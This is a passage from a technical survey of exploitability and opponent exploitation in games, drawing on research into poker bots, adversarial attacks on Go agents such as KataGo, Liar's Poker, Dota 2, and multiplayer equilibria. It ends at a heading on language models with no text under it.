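1. **Handle all hands together.** A player can hold any of up to 1,326 two-card hands. The opponent can't see which, so one lookup of its probabilities serves for all of them. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times as fast.
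2. **Sort the hands at the showdown.** A hand's value depends only on the total probability of the weaker and the stronger opposing hands. Going through the hands in order of strength, the calculation updates these totals instead of comparing every pair. This step became 7.7 times as fast.
3. **Merge equivalent suits.** This made the tree 21.5 times smaller.
4. **Split up the work.** After the first betting round the game divides into 24,570 independent parts, which take about 4.5 minutes each. One processor would need 76 days, and 72 processors need just over one.

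They then measured seven entrants from the 2010 computer poker competition, with these results in mbb/g:

| Program | Result against the top-ranked program | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper (top-ranked) | – | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

All seven were less exploitable than a program that always folds, which loses 750 mbb/g. But even the least exploitable could lose more than twice the 50 mbb/g that a strong professional hopes to win. Rockhopper ranked first although it was over twice as exploitable as either version of Hyperborean. PULPO was deliberately given a deterministic policy with a bad worst case in order to win more from weak opponents, and it won the part of the competition that rewards total winnings.

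Johanson and colleagues also found that larger abstractions gave less exploitable programs with each of four ways of grouping hands. They concluded that the opposite effect, known from toy games, is uncommon in practice. The University of Alberta's entries from 2007, 2008 and 2010 also became less exploitable as their abstractions grew.

However, solving an abstraction more precisely can make the resulting strategy more exploitable in the real game. As CFR ran, exploitability in the real game fell quickly and then slowly rose, while exploitability in the abstract game kept falling. Johanson and colleagues call this a form of overfitting. Deliberately changing the game during training sometimes reduced real-game exploitability slightly. For example, a 7% bonus for the winner of each hand reduced it from 267 to 261 mbb/g. They suggest that the distortion hides some of the errors that abstraction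 causes.

### Local best response in no-limit hold'em

No-limit hold'em is too large for this calculation, so Lisý and Bowling used local best response (LBR), which looks one action ahead. They tested Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in the 2016 competition, and two older Alberta programs. All four had used CFR to solve an abstraction. The table shows how much LBR won from each, in mbb/g:

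| What LBR could do | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only fold or call | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| Choose among 56 bet sizes in every round | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| Bet the pot or everything, in the last two rounds only | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| Choose among 56 bet sizes, in the last two rounds only | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

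Even Act1, the least exploitable of the four, can lose over four times as much as a program that folds every hand. This weakness was not visible in the competition results, where no match among the top three programs was decided by more than 24 mbb/g. Lisý and Bowling could not test the winner, Baby Tartanian8, but they expected it to be highly exploitable because its policy had been simplified to fit the competition's disk limit.

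LBR usually did much better against these bots when it had to wait until the third betting round to bet, as it had against the bot that always calls. Betting earlier could also make these bots fold while the pot was still small. The lower bound on exploitability can therefore depend heavily on a single setting of the attacker.

Most of the losses came from the programs treating similar hands as identical. LBR won thousands of mbb/g with pot-sized and all-in bets, which these programs' abstractions almost always include, so the programs had no trouble interpreting them. Letting LBR use bet sizes outside a program's abstraction raised the loss by another 319 mbb/g for Hyperborean 2013 but did not raise it for Hyperborean 2014.

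The bot that kept every hand distinct was still exploitable because it had room for only four actions. LBR won 1,849 mbb/g from it using seven well-chosen options. Rounding unfamiliar bets to a nearby size at random, instead of always rounding the same way, only cut the bot's loss against the 56 bet sizes from 2,403 to about 1,980 mbb/g. Lisý and Bowling concluded that no-limit programs needed a substantially different approach. The program in *DeepStack*, which appeared soon afterwards, used such an approach, and LBR could not beat it.

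### Exploiters trained with search

Timbers and colleagues published a stronger version of their exploiter in 2022. Against a bot that always calls in no-limit hold'em, it won 49.7 big blinds a hand out of a possible 50 or so, while the earlier version had won only 69% of the maximum. In small games with known exploitability, they tested it against policies from ten rounds of CFR+, which are close to equilibrium but still beatable, and it recovered between 95% and 99.9% of their exact exploitability.

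Against a reconstruction of Slumbot, the exploiter won 1,259 mbb/g using four actions. LBR won less than that when it could bet from the start, but it won 4,020 mbb/g when Lisý and Bowling made it wait before betting. The exploiter, which has no built-in knowledge of poker strategy, therefore showed that Slumbot was badly exploitable, but it won less than a third of what an opponent could.

Timbers and colleagues also attacked two Go agents that were trained with AlphaZero's method and differed only in how they learned to value positions. The stronger agent won about 77% of its games against the weaker one. The exploiter won roughly 40% of its games against the stronger agent and roughly 20% against the weaker one, so Timbers and colleagues judged the weaker agent to be less exploitable.

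These two results don't prove that either agent is exploitable, because an exploiter has to win more than half its games to set a lower bound above zero. The exploiter trained in stages against a target that ran 1, then 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally the full 800 simulations per move. It then won about 90% of its games. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, exploitability is at least about 0.8 out of a possible 1.

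Each experiment used about 128 of Google's TPU chips to play games and four more to train the network. The exploiters trained for 100,000 learning steps, an eighth of the number in AlphaZero's standard recipe for building an agent, but they still used far more hardware than most attackers have.

Neither of those Go agents had any special defence. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences for Go programs, two of them on KataGo, the strongest open-source one. Earlier researchers had trained an attacker that beat KataGo in 97% of games, even though it loses to human amateurs. KataGo's developer then added positions from the attack to its training, but a new attacker, trained with 6% as much computation as KataGo, still won 91% of its games. Tseng and colleagues next trained an attacker and KataGo in turn for nine rounds, much like a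 league with a single main exploiter. KataGo learned to beat the attackers it had practised against, but a new one won 81% of its games after using less than 5% of KataGo's training computation. Changing the type of neural network did not help either, as a new attacker won 78% of its games. The defender searched 65,536 positions before every move in that test, and in another where a later KataGo network lost 56% of its games. These experiments are among the few that train an agent against exploiters and then attack the finished agent with new ones. Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO or the method behind DeepNash might find and remove such weaknesses during training, but they did not test either.

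### Solly

Solly, the agent in *Beyond Reasoning*, plays reduced versions of Liar's Poker. Each player holds a few hidden digits, and players bid on how often a digit appears in all the hands combined. When everyone else challenges a bid and the bidder lets it stand, the bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid was right and loses one to each if it was wrong. In the main version, three players hold three digits each, and every digit is 1, 2 or 3.

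Solly learned by self-play with R-NaD, which has no convergence guarantee for three players. To measure its exploitability, its developers froze copies of Solly at different stages of training. They trained a DQN exploiter for a million steps in one seat, with two frozen copies in the other seats, and repeated this for each seat. Exploiters won about 1.0 unit per round against a Solly trained for only 10,000 steps and about 0.25 against the most experienced versions. A player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units per round.

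If all three players used Solly's policy and changed seats, each would average zero, so 0.25 is what one player gains by switching to the exploiter. This is a lower bound on the possible gain. The fall from 1.0 may mean that Solly became less exploitable, or that a fixed budget of a million steps became too small to find its remaining weaknesses. Solly itself learned from billions of hands. An exploiter with a network four times as large did no better, so network size probably wasn't the limit, but Solly's developers did not report a longer training run.

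In the two-player version, an exploiter won 0.12 units a hand from Solly over 1,000 hands, with a standard error of 0.03. Five experienced human players won 0.04 a hand over 100 hands, with a standard error of 0.10. Each played only 20 hands, so they had little chance to learn how Solly bids.

### Evidence from people

Matches against people are weaker evidence of exploitability than tests with trained exploiters, but people can find strategies that an agent's training never produced, such as the unusual attacks that Grandmasters used to beat AlphaStar. Ataraxos played its main series against a single champion.

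OpenAI's Dota 2 agent, OpenAI Five, faced a much larger group of opponents. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. Two games can show that an agent is strong, but not whether opponents could repeatedly exploit a weakness. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI therefore opened the agent to the public from 18 to 21 April to see whether creative or unfamiliar play could beat it consistently.

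Some teams beat OpenAI Five, and a few won repeatedly. Repeated wins by one team are stronger evidence of exploitability than the same number of wins by different teams, because they suggest that the team found a strategy it can reproduce. The overall win rate is less informative about this because it averages over everyone who played. It may also be slightly too high, since OpenAI counted abandoned games as wins for OpenAI Five, and some players may have left for reasons unrelated to the game.

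OpenAI Five had trained partly against past versions of itself from the same training run. Early in that run, it prioritized large group fights over gathering resources and fell far behind when the other team avoided fighting. It later learned to avoid fights when it was behind. The public matches tested it against styles that might never have appeared among those past versions, though only for four days.

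### The results side by side

The results use different units and attackers, so only some rows are comparable. "None" means the test did not show exploitability above zero.

| System | Training | Test | Result | Kind of bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus (limit hold'em) | CFR+ on the whole game | Exact best response | 0.986 mbb/g | Exact |
| Seven 2010 limit hold'em programs | Mostly approximate equilibria of abstractions | Exact best response | 135 to 422 mbb/g | Exact |
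| Act1 and Slumbot (no-limit hold'em) | CFR on an abstraction | LBR | At least 3,302 and 4,020 mbb/g | Lower |
| Slumbot, reconstructed | CFR on an abstraction | Exploiter trained with search | At least 1,259 mbb/g | Lower |
| DeepStack (no-limit hold'em) | Learned values, with CFR during play | LBR | LBR lost over 350 mbb/g | None |
| AlphaZero-style Go agents | Self-play with search | Exploiter trained in stages | Exploiter won about 90% | Lower |
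| KataGo, late 2023 | Self-play, with positions from known attacks | New attacker | Attacker won 91% | Lower |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Self-play, with games against the latest attacker | New attacker | Attacker won 81% | Lower |
| Laser Tag agents | Population of up to 80 opponents | New attackers | Attackers came out ahead after long training | Lower |
| Solly (three players) | Self-play with R-NaD | Exploiter in each seat | At least about 0.25 units a round | Lower |
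| Ataraxos (Stratego) | Regularized self-play, with search during play | 20 games against a champion | Won 15, drew 4, lost 1 | None |
| AlphaStar (StarCraft II) | League with exploiters | Games against people | Lost to some unusual attacks | None |
| OpenAI Five (Dota 2) | Self-play, partly against past versions | Four days of public games | A few teams won repeatedly | None |

The two KataGo figures are for a program that searched 512 positions a move. Tseng and colleagues count KataGo as superhuman from 64.

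### What a failed exploiter shows

A failed exploiter shows only that one method, with one budget and one starting point, did not find a weakness. Three of the targets above seemed safe until someone changed the attack. Exploiters trained directly against the Go agents won only 20% to 40% of games, while those trained in stages won 90%. The original KataGo attacker won no games against the defended program, but it won 92% after further training that used 8% as much computation as the defence. LBR lost to the bot that kept every hand distinct, but won heavily when given more bet sizes. DeepStack, and the better-trained chess agents that Timbers and colleagues' exploiter failed to beat, might also lose to a different attack.

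A failed attempt to exploit an agent is some evidence of how much effort exploiting it takes. Timbers and colleagues compared two Leduc poker policies with almost the same exploitability, 1.00 for always folding and 1.01 for a policy from seven rounds of CFR+. Their exploiter took longer to learn to beat the CFR+ policy, which has a less obvious weakness. The difficulty also depends on what the attacker knows. Tseng and colleagues' attackers could query the target's network without limit, and Timbers and colleagues' exploiter could look up its target's action probabilities. The best 2010 program could lose up to 135 mbb/g, but Johanson and colleagues doubt that an opponent without its full strategy could win even that much.

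An exploiter's failure to exploit an agent is more informative if researchers first run the exploiter on a target of similar size with a known weakness. If it can't find that weakness, its failure elsewhere means little. Researchers can also attack the same agent from several starting points. After KataGo had gone through nine rounds of defence, one attacker won 81% of its games against it, but only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move. Another attacker, trained over all nine rounds, still won 42% when KataGo searched 65,536.

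The same experiment shows how an exploiter that stops improving can make an agent look robust. The attackers did relatively badly against the versions of KataGo from rounds five, six and eight, but the attacker from round nine beat all three. Tseng and colleagues think that those versions were no more robust than the last one, and that their own attackers had stopped improving too early.

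## When is it safe to exploit a weak opponent?

Exploiting a weak opponent is completely safe only if the opponent makes mistakes that lose value even against equilibrium play. The player can then risk what it has already gained from those mistakes. Otherwise, a player must accept some exploitability to win more than an equilibrium policy would, and methods differ in how much they win for the risk they take.

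Equilibrium play doesn't lose on average, but it may win little from a bad opponent. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, tested this in limit hold'em with a near-equilibrium program called CFR5. One opponent, A60, could lose over 2,000 mbb/g to a best response, but CFR5 won only 93 from it. An approximate best response to a model of A60 won 2,170 from A60, but lost 305 to 701 mbb/g to each of the seven other programs it played.

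### The frontier between gain and risk

Suppose an opponent plays 50% Rock, 25% Paper and 25% Scissors. The uniform policy breaks even on average. Always playing Paper wins 0.25 per game on average, but its exploitability is 1, because an opponent who always plays Scissors beats it every game.

A player who will accept an exploitability of 0.1 could play the uniform policy 90% of the time and Paper the other 10%. This gives 30% Rock, 40% Paper and 30% Scissors, and gains 0.025 per game. Playing 33.3% Rock, 43.3% Paper and 23.3% Scissors gains 0.05 with the same exploitability. The first strategy takes its extra Paper equally from Rock and Scissors. The second gains more because it takes it all from Scissors, which does worst against this opponent, and it keeps Rock as protection in case the opponent switches to Scissors.

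No policy that risks losing at most 0.1 on average can gain more than 0.05 against this opponent. The gain is 0.25 times the policy's probability of Paper minus its probability of Scissors, with the subtraction done first. An opponent who always plays Scissors wins, on average, the probability of Paper minus that of Rock, and one who always plays Paper wins the probability of Rock minus that of Scissors. These two amounts add up to the probability of Paper minus that of Scissors. If neither is more than 0.1, that difference is at most 0.2, so the gain is at most 0.05.

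Repeating the calculation for other levels of risk gives the frontier, the largest possible gain at each level of exploitability:

| Exploitability allowed | Best policy (Rock/Paper/Scissors) | Gain per game | Gain from mixing Paper into uniform play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33/33/33 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 33/43/23 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 1/3 | 33/67/0 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 2/3 | 17/83/0 | 0.208 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0/100/0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

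Accepting the first third of the risk yields two-thirds of the possible gain. Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling proposed choosing policies on this frontier between risk and gain in 2004, but their method took too much computation for games much larger than rock-paper-scissors.

### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues found a way to reach the frontier in large games. They change the game so that a random draw before each hand, which the player can't see, decides how the opponent plays. With probability p the opponent must follow the model, and otherwise it can play however it likes. Solving this game with CFR gives the player a policy called a restricted Nash response. At p = 0 it is an ordinary equilibrium policy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

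In the rock-paper-scissors example, a free opponent can cancel the model's extra Rock when p is below 2/3, so the response is the uniform policy. Between 2/3 and 8/9, the response is 1/3 Rock and 2/3 Paper. Above 8/9, it is always Paper. These three strategies are on the frontier, and the frontier points between them are solutions only when p is exactly 2/3 or 8/9. The designer therefore can't set the exploitability directly and has to try several values of p.

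Johanson and colleagues proved that no policy with the same or lower exploitability does better against the opponent model than a restricted Nash response. A restricted Nash response is a best response to a mix of the model and the opponent that exploits the response most. Any policy that is no more exploitable does at least as well against that second opponent. If it also did better against the model, it would do better against the mix, which is impossible because the restricted Nash response is already a best response to it.

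They built models of seven programs, typically from five million observed hands each, and chose p so that each response had an exploitability of about 100 mbb/g. The table shows results for five of the programs, in mbb/g. The last two columns average each response's results over eight opponents, including the one it was built for:

| Opponent | CFR5 | Restricted Nash response to it | Best response to it | Restricted Nash response, average | Best response, average |
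|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 93 | 582 | 2,170 | 78 | −142 |
| A80 | 41 | 293 | 1,048 | 46 | −148 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 234 | 330 | 57 | −14 |
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 85 | 137 | 43 | −129 |
| S2298 | 17 | 31 | 33 | 54 | 2 |

CFR5 averaged 56 against the same eight opponents, so a restricted response designed to exploit the wrong program did about as well as equilibrium play. The restricted response's exploitability of 100 applies only within the abstraction that Johanson and colleagues solved. Its real exploitability was probably higher, as with other programs built on abstractions.

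Restricted responses' winnings also drop less when the opponent changes slightly. S1239 and S1399 came from the same equilibrium solver, run for different numbers of iterations. The best response to S1399 won 75 mbb/g against S1239, 31 mbb/g less than the best response to S1239 won. With restricted responses, the difference was 6 mbb/g.

To play against unknown opponents, Johanson and colleagues gave a program four of these responses and let it choose among them based on its results so far. In 1,000-hand matches against two competition programs it had no model of, it won more than CFR5 did. The same program did poorly when given four best responses instead.

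### Models built from limited data

A restricted Nash response is on the frontier for the model, which may not match the real opponent. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, tested this on a slightly too aggressive program that could lose at most 28 mbb/g within their abstraction. They found three problems:

- As p increased, the responses won more from the model but eventually won less from the program itself.
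- With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the responses both more exploitable and less profitable.
- Games in which the program played itself were useless as data. The model had to guess in situations that the program avoided, and its default guess was that the program would call.

Their solution, the data-biased response, uses a separate probability at each information set. One version sets the chance that the opponent must follow the model to

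P_max × n/(s + n)

where n is the number of times the researchers saw the opponent act at that information set, P_max is the highest confidence allowed, and s sets how quickly confidence grows. With P_max = 0.9 and s = 1, the chance is 0.45 after one observation and 0.81 after nine. With no observations it is zero, so the solver assumes a worst-case opponent there instead of guessing.

Data-biased responses stopped overfitting when confidence grew with the number of observations. Dropping the default guess but fully trusting a single observation did not prevent overfitting. Responses built from only 100 or 1,000 games gained little, but with P_max below 1 they were also only slightly more exploitable. The method also worked with self-play data, though less well.

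Johanson and Bowling show that the formula has a Bayesian interpretation. A Bayesian player starts with a prior belief about the opponent and updates it with each observation. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) gives an exact algorithm for computing a best response to the average of the updated beliefs. The data-biased response instead maximizes its worst-case payoff over a set of priors, so it depends less on choosing the right one.

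*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* also replaces the single estimate with a set of policies that contains the opponent's real policy with high probability. Suppose an opponent has played 50 Rocks, 25 Papers and 25 Scissors in 100 games. The usual 95% ranges put Rock at 40% or more and Scissors at 34% or less, so Paper should win at least 0.06 per game. With the same proportions after 20 games, Rock could be as low as 28% and Scissors as high as 44%, so Paper could lose 0.16 per game. A cautious player would therefore keep playing the uniform policy after 20 games and start exploiting the opponent after 100.

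Some methods use a general model of human error instead of data. One such model is a quantal opponent, which makes large mistakes less often than small ones. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) found that several ways of exploiting such opponents produced highly exploitable policies. Restricted quantal response was significantly less exploitable than the other methods tested.

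#### Cards the player never sees

Johanson and Bowling's data included both players' cards in every hand. In real poker, a player who folds doesn't show their cards, so their opponent can't simply count how often they bet with each hand. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) shows that existing methods fail to model opponents accurately, even in small games and when the opponent never changes its policy.

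To learn more about an opponent, a player may have to call bets that it would normally fold to, which costs money and can be exploitable. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) requires every policy the agent uses, including those meant only to gather information, to have a worst-case result no more than ρ below that of its starting policy. A wrong model of the opponent can then reduce the agent's winnings but can't push its worst case below that limit.

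### Risking only what the opponent has given away

All these methods accept some risk of losing to a strong opponent. Ganzfried and Sandholm studied whether a player can exploit opponents and still expect at least the value of the game over a whole match, whoever the opponent is. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) reports that Ganzfried and Sandholm first conjectured that this was impossible, then disproved their conjecture in 2015.

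Safe exploitation is possible when the opponent's policy is not a best response to some equilibrium policy of the player's. The opponent then does worse against that equilibrium policy than it could have, and Ganzfried and Sandholm call this loss a gift. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium policy is uniform, and every policy is a best response to it. The 50/25/25 opponent therefore gives no gifts, and no player can exploit it with complete safety.

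Gifts occur in poker, but many mistakes are not gifts. In Kuhn poker, one equilibrium policy for the first player bluffs with the Jack one time in three. Against this policy, a second player who calls too often with the Queen gives no gift, because calling and folding lose the same amount on average. But calling with the Jack loses two chips instead of one, which is a gift of one chip.

Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms keep a running budget of gifts. One plays the most profitable policy whose exploitability is no higher than the current budget. Another plays an equilibrium policy until the budget is at least as large as the exploitability of a full best response to its model of the opponent.

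Suppose rock-paper-scissors has an extra action, Forfeit, which loses a point to the other three, and the opponent forfeits once and then plays 50/25/25. The budget is now 1, so the player can use the 33/43/23 policy, which risks 0.1 per game. The budget rises by 0.2 whenever the opponent plays Rock and falls by 0.1 whenever it plays Paper or Scissors. It grows by 0.05 per game on average and has less than a 1% chance of ever running out. If the opponent instead always plays Scissors after forfeiting, it wins an average of 0.1 per game for ten games, which only recovers the point it forfeited, and then the player returns to the uniform policy.

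The budget must count what the player's policy earns on average against each of the opponent's moves, not what the player actually won. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player uses the uniform policy in the first game and, if it wins, risks that point by playing Paper in the second. It wins the first game a third of the time by luck. An opponent who expects this can play Scissors in the second game, so the player loses 1/3 of a point on average over the two games.

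When cards are hidden, the budget also has to allow for how the opponent would have played hands it didn't hold. The algorithm assumes the opponent would have played them as well as possible, so the budget counts only the mistakes the player has observed.

McCracken and Bowling's earlier method, safe policy selection, doesn't need gifts. It adds a small allowance to the budget in each game, such as 1/t in game t, so it can begin to exploit the 50/25/25 opponent. The allowances add up to about 9.8 points over 10,000 games, an average of about 0.001 per game. Jeary and Turrini point out that the safety proof covers only infinitely long matches.

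#### Starting from an imperfect policy

Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms need an exact equilibrium policy, which nobody has for no-limit hold'em. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case result of the agent's starting policy. If the opponent wins less than it would in that worst case, the difference counts as a gift.

This makes the algorithms usable with approximate policies, but the guarantee weakens as the starting policy becomes more exploitable. An agent that started from the policy of Act1, the highly exploitable no-limit bot, would collect large "gifts" even from an opponent playing a perfect equilibrium, and could then use them on risky attempts at exploitation. Under the guarantee, it could still lose as much as Act1 can.

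### Exploiting during search

Restricted Nash responses cover the whole game, so the program has to solve the game again whenever its model changes. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, adapt only the part of the game that is still to come. Their safe exploitation search builds on safe subgame solving and chooses a policy that maximizes

α × (average improvement if the opponent's hands follow the estimate) + (1 − α) × (improvement against the opponent's best hand)

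Each improvement is relative to the program's original strategy. The estimate gives only the probability that the opponent holds each hand at this point, given its play so far. The solver assumes that the opponent will play the rest of the hand well.

Liu and colleagues compared this with a version that also assumed the opponent would follow the model until the end of the hand. Both used the same estimates, which contained small errors, against an opponent made by distorting a near-equilibrium policy at 30% of its information sets:

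| α | Winnings, hands only | Winnings, hands and later play | Exploitability, hands only | Exploitability, hands and later play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 29 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 6.2 | 1.6 | 28 | 35 |
| 0.7 | 6.0 | −27 | 42 | 134 |
| 1 | 3.3 | −89 | 55 | 981 |

Trusting the model for the rest of the hand lost money even though its errors were small. Using only the estimated hands gained about 1 at best, partly because this opponent was close to equilibrium and left little to exploit. In a separate test, the search won about as much as restricted Nash responses that had 19 times as much computing time per round, and was much less exploitable.

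Liu and colleagues proved a limit on exploitability that includes the term 2Δ/(1 − (2τ + 1)α), where Δ measures the flaws in the original strategy and τ is the largest relative difference between a hand's estimated probability and its probability in equilibrium. If the estimate makes one hand twice as likely as in equilibrium, so that τ = 1, the term is 2Δ at α = 0 and 5Δ at α = 0.2, and there is no guarantee once α reaches 1/3. The guarantee is therefore weakest against the most unusual opponents, who may also be the most profitable to exploit.

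Other researchers have combined restricted Nash responses with depth-limited search. The solver keeps two copies of the opponent, one that follows the opponent model and one that plays freely. Where the search stops, the solver merges the two copies' probabilities for each hand so that a single value network can evaluate the position.

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* that strict safety is too demanding when the program's normal play is already exploitable. They require only that adapting to the opponent doesn't make the program more exploitable.

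### Opponents that teach a false model

An opponent can deliberately play badly until the agent adapts, then switch to a policy that beats the adapted agent. Tuomas Sandholm named this the get-taught-and-exploited problem. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can play Rock half the time for 100 games against an agent that plays uniformly, break even on average, and then switch to Scissors when the agent starts playing Paper. A larger sample doesn't help the agent, because its model of the opponent is accurate until the opponent switches.

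Limiting an agent's exploitability reduces its loss when the opponent switches strategy. An agent that always plays Paper loses a point per game once the opponent switches to Scissors, while an agent on the frontier with an exploitability of 0.1 loses 0.1. Under Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule, an opponent can't gain on average by pretending to be weak, because the agent risks only what the opponent has already given up.

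Low-regret learning protects a player differently, by limiting its average loss per game. After 10,000 games of rock-paper-scissors, a player using regret matching has an average regret of at most 0.035, so it wins at least about 0.215 per game against the 50/25/25 opponent and loses at most 0.035 per game against anyone. That loss can still total up to 346 points over the match. An opponent who knows the learning rule can predict each new policy, respond to it, and win some of those points.

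In 2023, Lanctot and other researchers proposed a benchmark in which agents play repeated rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs from past tournaments, some of them deliberately weak. The scores reflect both an agent's average winnings and how much it loses to the program that does best against it. Several reinforcement-learning, online-learning and language-model agents learned to exploit the weaker programs but lost to the strongest ones. The exploitability score covers only those 43 programs, so it is a lower bound on an agent's true exploitability.

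Some recent methods try to learn when to adapt. The network in *AlphaExploitem* adjusts its play based on the previous hands of a match. It won more from weak opponents, including kinds it hadn't trained against, and did no worse against near-equilibrium ones. Neither kind of opponent sets traps, so these matches don't show how it would do against one that does. In Leduc poker, *StratFormer* (2026) first trains its model to imitate an equilibrium policy and also uses that policy to construct weak opponents.

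*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) presents an agent with an explicit worst-case guarantee. Between hands, the agent adjusts a restricted response according to its confidence in its model of the opponent, and it calculates the exact worst case of each new policy over the whole game tree. This calculation is possible only in games small enough to solve.

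## What changes with more than two players, or with language models?

With more than two players, an equilibrium policy no longer protects the agent that plays it, because the opponents may follow a different equilibrium or work together. Training a language model against an attacker is a two-player game, but the players' interests aren't exactly opposed. The winner is also decided by another model, which can be wrong.

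### Three lemonade stands

*Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (2012) describes the Lemonade Stand game, in which three players each choose where to put a stand on an island every day for 100 days. They choose at the same time, without communicating, from twelve spots laid out like the numbers on a clock. Each player earns the sum of the distances to the next stand in each direction. The payoffs add up to 24, so a fair share is 8. If two players choose the same spot, they earn 6 each and the third earns 12.

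Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium. With A at 12, B at 4 and C at 8, each player earns 8, and nobody can earn more by moving alone. Another equilibrium puts A at 6, B at 2 and C at 10. If A follows the first while B and C follow the second, the stands are at 12, 2 and 10. A earns only 2 + 2 = 4, and the others earn 10 each. Each player followed an equilibrium, yet A could have doubled its earnings by moving to 6.

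In *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021) point out that with more than two players, an equilibrium policy's guarantee holds only if everyone plays the same equilibrium, and no player can make the others do so.

Two players can also gang up on the third. If B and C set up directly opposite each other, A earns 6 wherever it goes, and B and C share the other 18. They don't need to communicate, because one can stay put while the other moves to the opposite spot. A player who picks a spot at random averages at least 6 whatever the others do. No policy can guarantee more, so even perfect training leaves A's guaranteed payoff 2 short of a fair share of 8.

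Researchers often measure progress in many-player games with NashConv, which adds up what each player could gain by switching policy while the others keep theirs. If it is zero, the policies form a Nash equilibrium, but any of them could still do poorly against other opponents.

### Replacing the equilibrium with AlphaRank

PSRO normally finds an equilibrium of the meta-game in every round. With more than two players, there may be many equilibria, and finding even one is intractable in general. Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, replaced it with AlphaRank, which weights policies as follows:

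1. List every combination of one policy per player.
2. Draw an arrow from one combination to another if only one player's policy differs and that player earns more in the second.
3. Follow the arrows at random, with a small chance of going backwards.
4. Weight each combination by the share of time spent there.

This gives a single answer and requires only solving a set of linear equations. But it can fail with ordinary best responses, even in a two-player zero-sum game. The numbers below follow the pattern of Muller and colleagues' example and show what the row policy wins:

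| | A | B | C | D | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −10 | 1 | 10 | −0.1 |
| B | 10 | 0 | −100 | 1 | −0.1 |
| C | −1 | 100 | 0 | −10 | −0.1 |
| D | −10 | −1 | 10 | 0 | −0.1 |
| X | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

X beats everything, so always playing X is the only equilibrium. Starting from C, the algorithm adds D, then A, then B. AlphaRank now gives weight to all four, and the best response to the mixture is C, because it beats B by a huge margin. C is already in the population, so training stops without finding X, and the final mixture loses more than 30 per game to C.

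Muller and colleagues fixed this by training each new policy to beat as much of the mixture as possible, however narrowly. X beats all of it, so the method adds X to the population. They proved that if the players share one population, the repaired method finds at least part of the group of policies that AlphaRank favors in the full game. If each player has its own population, the guarantee also requires that each new policy not already be in the population.

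In random games with up to five players and 30 strategies each, the new kind of response found more of the policies that AlphaRank favors than ordinary best responses did. The poker experiments used ordinary best responses, which the proofs don't cover. In two-player Kuhn poker, AlphaRank reduced NashConv about as fast as an exact equilibrium solver. In three-player Leduc poker, where an exact solver was impractical, AlphaRank converged fastest. Equal weights came second for most of training, but projected replicator dynamics eventually caught up with them.

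### Correlated equilibrium

Marris and colleagues chose a different target, which they illustrate with two drivers at a junction. Suppose a driver earns 1 by going alone and 0 by waiting, and each driver loses 10 in a crash. Without a signal, the only equilibrium that treats the drivers alike has each of them going one time in eleven. They crash in 1 of every 121 meetings, both wait in 100, and earn zero on average. A traffic light that picks one driver at random earns each of them 0.5 on average, and neither gains by ignoring it if the other obeys.

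In a correlated equilibrium, a trusted device, such as a traffic light, draws a combination of actions and tells each player only its own part, and no player gains by doing something else. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no player gains by deciding to ignore the device before hearing its recommendation.

These equilibria are much easier to compute than Nash equilibria because the conditions on the probabilities are linear. Most games have many of them, so Marris and colleagues pick the one with the smallest sum of squared probabilities, which spreads play as evenly as the conditions allow. Their version of PSRO, called JPSRO, assigns probabilities to combinations of policies instead of to each player's policies separately. It provably converges for the same reason as double oracle.

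The tests of JPSRO used small games and exact best responses. In three-player Kuhn poker, several solvers reached a coarse correlated equilibrium to within numerical accuracy. In Trade Comm, where two players with identical payoffs must work out a compatible trade, exact solvers for coarse correlated equilibria found the highest possible total payoff, but the usual PSRO solvers did not. JPSRO also found the highest total payoff in Sheriff, a bargaining game between a smuggler and an inspector.

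Neither substitute restores the lost guarantee. Players still have to agree on a device, and the definition rules out only gains that a player could make by deviating alone. For example, if a device assigned evenly spaced lemonade stands, B and C could ignore it, stand opposite each other, and raise their joint earnings from 16 to 18. Correlated solvers are therefore better suited to groups of agents that train and play together than to an agent that has to face agents it didn't train with.

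### A language model and its attacker

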